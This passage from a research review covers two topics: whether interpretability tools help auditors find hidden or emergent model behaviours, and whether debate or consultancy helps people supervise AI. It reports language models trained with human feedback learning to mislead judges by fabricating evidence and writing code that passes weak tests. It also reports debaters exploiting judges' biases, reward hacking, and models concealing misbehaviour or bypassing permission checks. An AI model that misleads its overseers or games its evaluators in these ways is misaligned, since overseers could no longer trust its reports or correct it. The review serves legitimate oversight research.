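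Some of the gain may come from making up for the agent's weak reasoning. A simple program that saw only the ten decisions and knew that the rule was a decision tree scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. The last score is almost the same as that of relevance patching. An auditor wouldn't normally know the form of the rule, but the comparison shows that the ten decisions contained more information than the agent extracted.

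Relevance patching helped the agent work out which information the rule used. When models had no trained explanation, the agent scored 78.4 out of 100 on this task with relevance patching and 61.6 without it, while the simple program scored 68.0. Finding the rule's exact cut-off points was harder, which may be why the gain in accuracy was smaller.

The experiment doesn't measure quite the same thing as the bound. The agent received either the explanation or a tool's output, never both, so we don't know what a tool would add for an agent that had already read the explanation. The models were also very small, and the rules were much simpler than anything an auditor is likely to meet.

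### Predicting the effect of an edit

Models also behave in odd ways that nobody trained into them on purpose. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated process called CHIVE to find such behaviours in ordinary models and test what causes them. It collects 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, which come mostly from real chatbot conversations. An AI agent then picks out unexpected behaviours, edits the prompts and measures whether each behaviour becomes more or less common.

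One behaviour involved a short program with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers, "max" and "min". The function picks a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9.

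Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The original names seem to have caused the mistake by implying a range that ended near the maximum. This explanation predicts what will happen when the names change, so it can be tested without judging whether it sounds convincing.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A second agent reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The test uses edits that changed this frequency either by at least 50 points, which count as true cases, or by at most 15, which count as false cases. The randomNum edit changed it by 83 points, so it was a true case.

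The agent could work from the conversation alone or also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the model's activity at a chosen word. The table shows how well each agent's probabilities separated true claims from false ones, using the same measure as Steyvers and colleagues, on which guessing scores 50%.

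| Agent | Conversation alone | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

No tool helped any agent do better than it did with the conversation alone, and two tools made Gemini's results clearly worse. The test used 1,294 claims about Gemma, enough that a benefit of several points would probably have shown up. The researchers also found no uplift with a second target model, with different limits on tool use, or after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. Hostility towards the tools is unlikely to explain this result, because Karvonen is the first author of the paper that introduced activation oracles.

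#### What the tools left out

The agents made some use of the tools. On the randomNum question, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names were the cause.

In another case the same tool misled the agent. Gemma had to call a program that looks up a channel's goals on Twitch, a video-streaming site. The user hadn't named a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated program mentioned in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the tool's descriptions were about famous streamers. The agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference, and lowered its probability of an effect from 56% to 32%. Changing the default actually stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc".

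To predict the effect of an edit, the agent needs to know what causes the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues searched for statements of cause in the output of the natural-language autoencoder, but not of the other two tools. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, they found the cause explicitly stated for three (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the agent could already learn from the conversation.

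The tools also shifted the agent's answers towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Its ability to tell which edits mattered hardly changed (the signal-detection measure *d′* went from about 1.26 to 1.21), but it became more reluctant to say that an edit mattered (*c* rose from about 0.02 to 0.27).

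### Why implanted behaviours are easier to find

| | AuditBench | Pando | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the behaviour** | Researchers trained it in | Researchers trained it in | Arose in ordinary training |
| **The investigator's task** | Name the hidden behaviour | Predict the model's decisions | Predict the effect of an edit |
| **Comparison without the tool** | Ordinary chat | Ten decisions | The conversation |
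| **Uplift from internal tools** | 7 points on the easiest class, none or negative elsewhere | 3–5 points from gradient methods, none from the others | None |

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast between AuditBench and CHIVE to the traces that intensive training on one unusual behaviour leaves in a model's activity, even when the conversation is about something else. For example, other researchers have trained models to keep a secret word. An investigator can often find the word by looking for ideas that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation.

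In CHIVE, the cause is already part of the conversation. A tool can correctly detect that Gemma is representing the names "max" and "min", but the agent can read those names there and has to determine whether they caused the mistake.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the training method matters. The researchers gave small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's replies.

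A more realistic method, which worked the habit into the data for one of the model's original training stages, produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret. The best results generally came from comparing a model with a version that didn't have the habit, but auditors of a new model may have nothing suitable to compare it with. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

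Whether researchers implanted the behaviour can't fully explain the difference in results, because they also implanted the rules in Pando, and most internal tools failed there too. The agent's task may also contribute. In AuditBench, any hint about the topic can help the agent decide what to ask next, whereas in Pando and CHIVE the agent can already see every possible cause and has to work out which one matters. The type of tool may matter too, because the only methods that helped in Pando estimate the effect of a change, while all three tools in CHIVE describe the model's current activity. Testing gradient methods, which estimate such effects, on CHIVE's claims would help separate these explanations.

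*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, also concludes that current tools give investigating agents no clear gains. But it cites Karvonen and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support.

### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Anthropic often uses tools like these in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a new model, for instance to support a claim that a model knew it was concealing misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their result means for such claims in a post about CHIVE on Anthropic's alignment blog.

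The CHIVE paper describes its test as a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does by trying it, without an interpretability tool, whereas companies use the tools where they can't check this way. The behaviours in system cards are also more sophisticated than most of those in CHIVE, and may leave clearer signs in the model's activity. Investigators can concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, while the test averages over all cases. Evidence that a model is representing deception could also be useful even if it doesn't establish what caused a particular action.

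But many of these claims rely on an unstated causal assumption. Suppose a tool suggests that a model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check if it hadn't, which is a prediction about different conditions. CHIVE tests such predictions in cases where researchers can check the answer, and the tools didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the model's activity.

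They also report that most case studies in system cards don't compare a tool's findings with what someone could conclude from the conversation alone. Without that comparison, readers generally can't tell how much evidence the tool added. If the conversation already suggests that the model was hiding something, a matching result from the tool may be useful confirmation, but readers can mistake it for an independent discovery.

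The comparison can take little effort. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, such as replying in Russian to a prompt in English. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. An investigator would still have to find out which guess was right, and CHIVE's results suggest that current tools help little with that step.

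## Experiments on people who supervise AI with AI assistance

Someone who investigates a model's internals usually has one question and plenty of time, but companies also need quick judgments on huge numbers of answers, partly because they train new models on those judgments. As models improve, fewer people can tell whether an answer is right. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight", and many proposed solutions give the supervisor help from AI.

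In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so judges can reach answers they couldn't work out alone. In consultancy, which researchers mostly use as a comparison for debate, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

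Both methods give judges more arguments to read, so either could make them surer without making them more accurate.

### What happens when models learn to win approval

An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows why unaided judges are a problem. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on people's approval. Asking people to judge every attempt by the model would be too slow, so the training uses a program that imitates their judgments.

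Wen and colleagues trained small models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. Judges had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

After training, judges approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs. On the reading questions, approval rose by 6.0 points with one reward and 9.4 with another. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but judges accepted many more wrong answers:

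| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading, reward based on judgments of similar answers** | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Reading, reward based on general chatbot preferences** | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programming** | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the programming task, the judges' error rate rose by 14.4 percentage points, almost exactly as much as their approval rate. Since correctness hardly changed, nearly all the extra approval must have gone to incorrect programs. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen what looked like a clear improvement.

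The judges spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. But the programs had become harder to read, and faulty ones could now pass all the tests a judge wrote. On the reading questions, the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less.

After training, judges also reported full confidence in more of the wrong answers to reading questions. This result is less certain because the payment scheme discouraged judges from saying they were unsure.

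The programming result was partly a product of the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with real judges almost as closely as the judges agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled judges far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the misleading behavior. The models were tiny by today's standards, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact figures.

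### Can judges do better than simply agreeing?

If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 75% of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that researchers should test whether assisted judges can beat this baseline. Always agreeing catches none of the model's mistakes, so a method that scores a little lower overall might still be worthwhile if it catches some.

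For the same reason, Recchia and colleagues compared each form of assistance with a version of consultancy in which the AI argues for the answer it would itself give. This baseline is harder to beat than a consultant that is wrong half the time, because people can do well just by believing the AI.

#### Arguments for both answers

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered each question alone, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

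People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always agreeing with the model. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

In an exploratory analysis, the two-sided arguments did help when the model was wrong. They also made people less willing to follow the model in general. A person who started undecided and shifted by the average amount would have ended up about 74% sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them.

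This caution made confidence less accurate overall. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.376 for people who had read both arguments and 0.329 for the others. Recchia and colleagues point out that the model was usually right, so people who trusted it more had good reason to be more confident.

In all, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its answers, pieced the right answer together from them, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

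#### Research that confirmed the model's mistakes

Judges in the second study had internet access and much more time: 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of research per question. They first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model.

People who had the list scored no better than those who didn't (73% versus 74%). Participants were no more accurate than if they had always agreed with GPT-4, even though they did about 1,700 hours of research in total if everyone spent the suggested 20 minutes.

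Their scores also suggest that many largely agreed with GPT-4. The standard deviation of scores was 4 percentage points among people who saw only GPT-4's answers, compared with 12 in a separate group of ten people who researched the same questions without any AI. Scores would probably vary less if most people were following the same source.

The ten people without AI averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people who had it. Ten people are too few to conclude that the AI was useless, but their results don't show that people needed it.

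Online research made people surer of GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People who found support for one claim in an answer may then have trusted its conclusion. Online research still had some value, because people moved less towards GPT-4's answers when these were wrong than when they were right.

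#### An earlier success

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a model did better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because they talked longer about harder questions.

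If this explanation is correct, the advantage came from knowledge that people had and the model lacked. The advantage would shrink as models learn more, which is when people would most need help supervising them.

### Evidence that debate helps

Two later studies are more encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In each session, a judge judged a claim, questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources.

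| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| **Consultancy** | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Rating every answer at 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Judges did slightly worse than this before either kind of help, better after a debate, and much worse after a consultancy. The scores are approximate because they treat a rating from 0 to 100 as a probability, and judges who gave ratings below 40 probably didn't mean that the other answer was more likely.

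Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the difference was only 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance. Judges were less accurate after consultancy mainly because more of them abandoned correct answers. Those with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

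#### Changing wrong answers without changing right ones

In an October 2026 study, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The counts in the last two rows follow from the paper's percentages:

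| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy before** | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| **Accuracy after** | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| **Confidence before (0–100)** | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| **Confidence after (0–100)** | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| **Wrong at first, then right** | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| **Right at first, then wrong** | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy increased people's confidence by 16 points but did not improve their accuracy. They gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones, so the consultants persuaded them without helping them tell which answer was true. Debate led people to give up wrong answers about three times as often as right ones.

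The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate. This group happened to start below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 57.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

Another 232 people in the study read a debate and answered again before they discussed the question with others. Including them, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. This is stronger evidence that debate helps, but the gain is only about 10 points, and people were still wrong about four times in ten.

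Human-only discussions didn't improve accuracy further. It was 63.0% before the discussions and 62.2% after. Among participants who had started with a mistaken view of the general topic, confidence rose from 62.8 to 68.2 during these discussions while accuracy stayed at 48%.

Combining separate votes looked more useful. Carro and colleagues sorted judges into groups of three after the fact and gave more weight to the more confident ones. These groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, compared with 45.8% before it. Judges' confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy. Among judges pooled from the debate and human-discussion groups, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher.

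### Can rhetoric win a debate?

Another October 2026 study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues), casts doubt on both debate and judges' confidence. Each of the 369 participants read an AI debate about a detective story without seeing the story itself. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants received a small bonus if they chose correctly.

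In most of the debates, the researchers had changed how one side argued. That side might use technical jargon, speak at greater length, reason fallaciously, or keep returning to the facts it had presented first. They did this equally often to the debater who was right and the one who was wrong.

People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker's arguments had been altered, and 49.7% when the second speaker's had. The reported shift towards the altered side is half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but no single technique's estimate was statistically significant.

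Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect, but they also included an extra reason. Some people may have responded to that reason rather than to the length, which wouldn't be a bias.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. They tested each altered version on six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result shows that rhetoric chosen for its effect on AI judges can also sway people, but it probably overstates how much such rhetoric would sway them in an ordinary debate.

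#### Confident judges who were wrong

Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. There were 107 of them, too few to show that they did worse than guessing, but their confidence was clearly a poor guide to whether they were right.

Judges in general did little better, choosing the real culprit about 51% of the time in both the unaltered and the altered debates (calculated from the paper's figures). The rhetoric didn't reduce average accuracy because it helped the right side as often as the wrong one. It would reduce accuracy if dishonest debaters used it more often or more effectively than honest ones.

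No one judged the cases without a debate, so we can't tell whether or how the debates affected people's accuracy. The innocent suspects were also chosen to be plausible, since readers of the original stories had often suspected them.

Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may have been easier, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to speaking order.

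The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read an altered debate. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Discounting a manipulative argument doesn't help when its conclusion is right. Judges who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Attention to evidence may help, or some stories may just have had more revealing physical clues.

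### What could reconcile the studies?

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. In the COVID-19 study, the consultant was wrong half the time, which made believing it a bad strategy. The paper's figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong.

If participants had behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 75% of the time, like the models that Recchia and colleagues used, they would have been right about 72% of the time. That is slightly more often than after debate (70.1%), but less often than if they had always agreed with the consultant. This projection is rough, since people might trust a better consultant more, but it suggests that debate's advantage over consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong.

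A consultant that is wrong half the time is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that may be deceiving its supervisors, but a poor one for an AI that is usually right and whose supervisors need to catch rare mistakes. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and judges use debate to review 1,000 of its answers. If the judges are right 70% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong, they will catch 35 of the 50 wrong answers but also reject 285 of the 950 right ones. The review might still be worthwhile if someone can recheck the rejected answers.

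The studies also differ in what the truthful debater could say. Carro and colleagues show one debate in which the truthful side mentions that the supersonic airliner Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other side has to maintain that no one had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, which sounds weak to anyone who has heard of Concorde. In the detective debates, both sides interpreted the same evidence and neither could invent facts. The truthful side had no false fact to expose, so judges had to rely more on how convincing each interpretation sounded.

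This may also explain why confidence was informative in only one of the two studies. Judges have good reason to be confident when they recognise a fact from elsewhere, but may have none when they find one interpretation of a fictional crime more compelling.

Earlier research partly fits this account. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges and debaters had the same information, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly. In their own study, debate gave AI judges mixed results. When the judges were not instructed to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so the debaters had less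 to teach them.

The amount of pressure on debaters to win also matters. The debaters in the two favourable studies followed instructions to argue for a side but had no training against judges. The selection in the detective study added a little pressure to win, and the training in the 2024 experiment added much more. If companies use debate to train models, the debaters will learn whatever wins, which may include both exposing lies and exploiting judges' weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments with mixed results. In one, training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

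A more decisive experiment would train debaters to win and let the model choose which answer to argue for. It would compare human judges who see a debate, human judges who see only the model's case, and a rule of always agreeing with the model. It would also need enough wrong answers to measure how many the judges catch.
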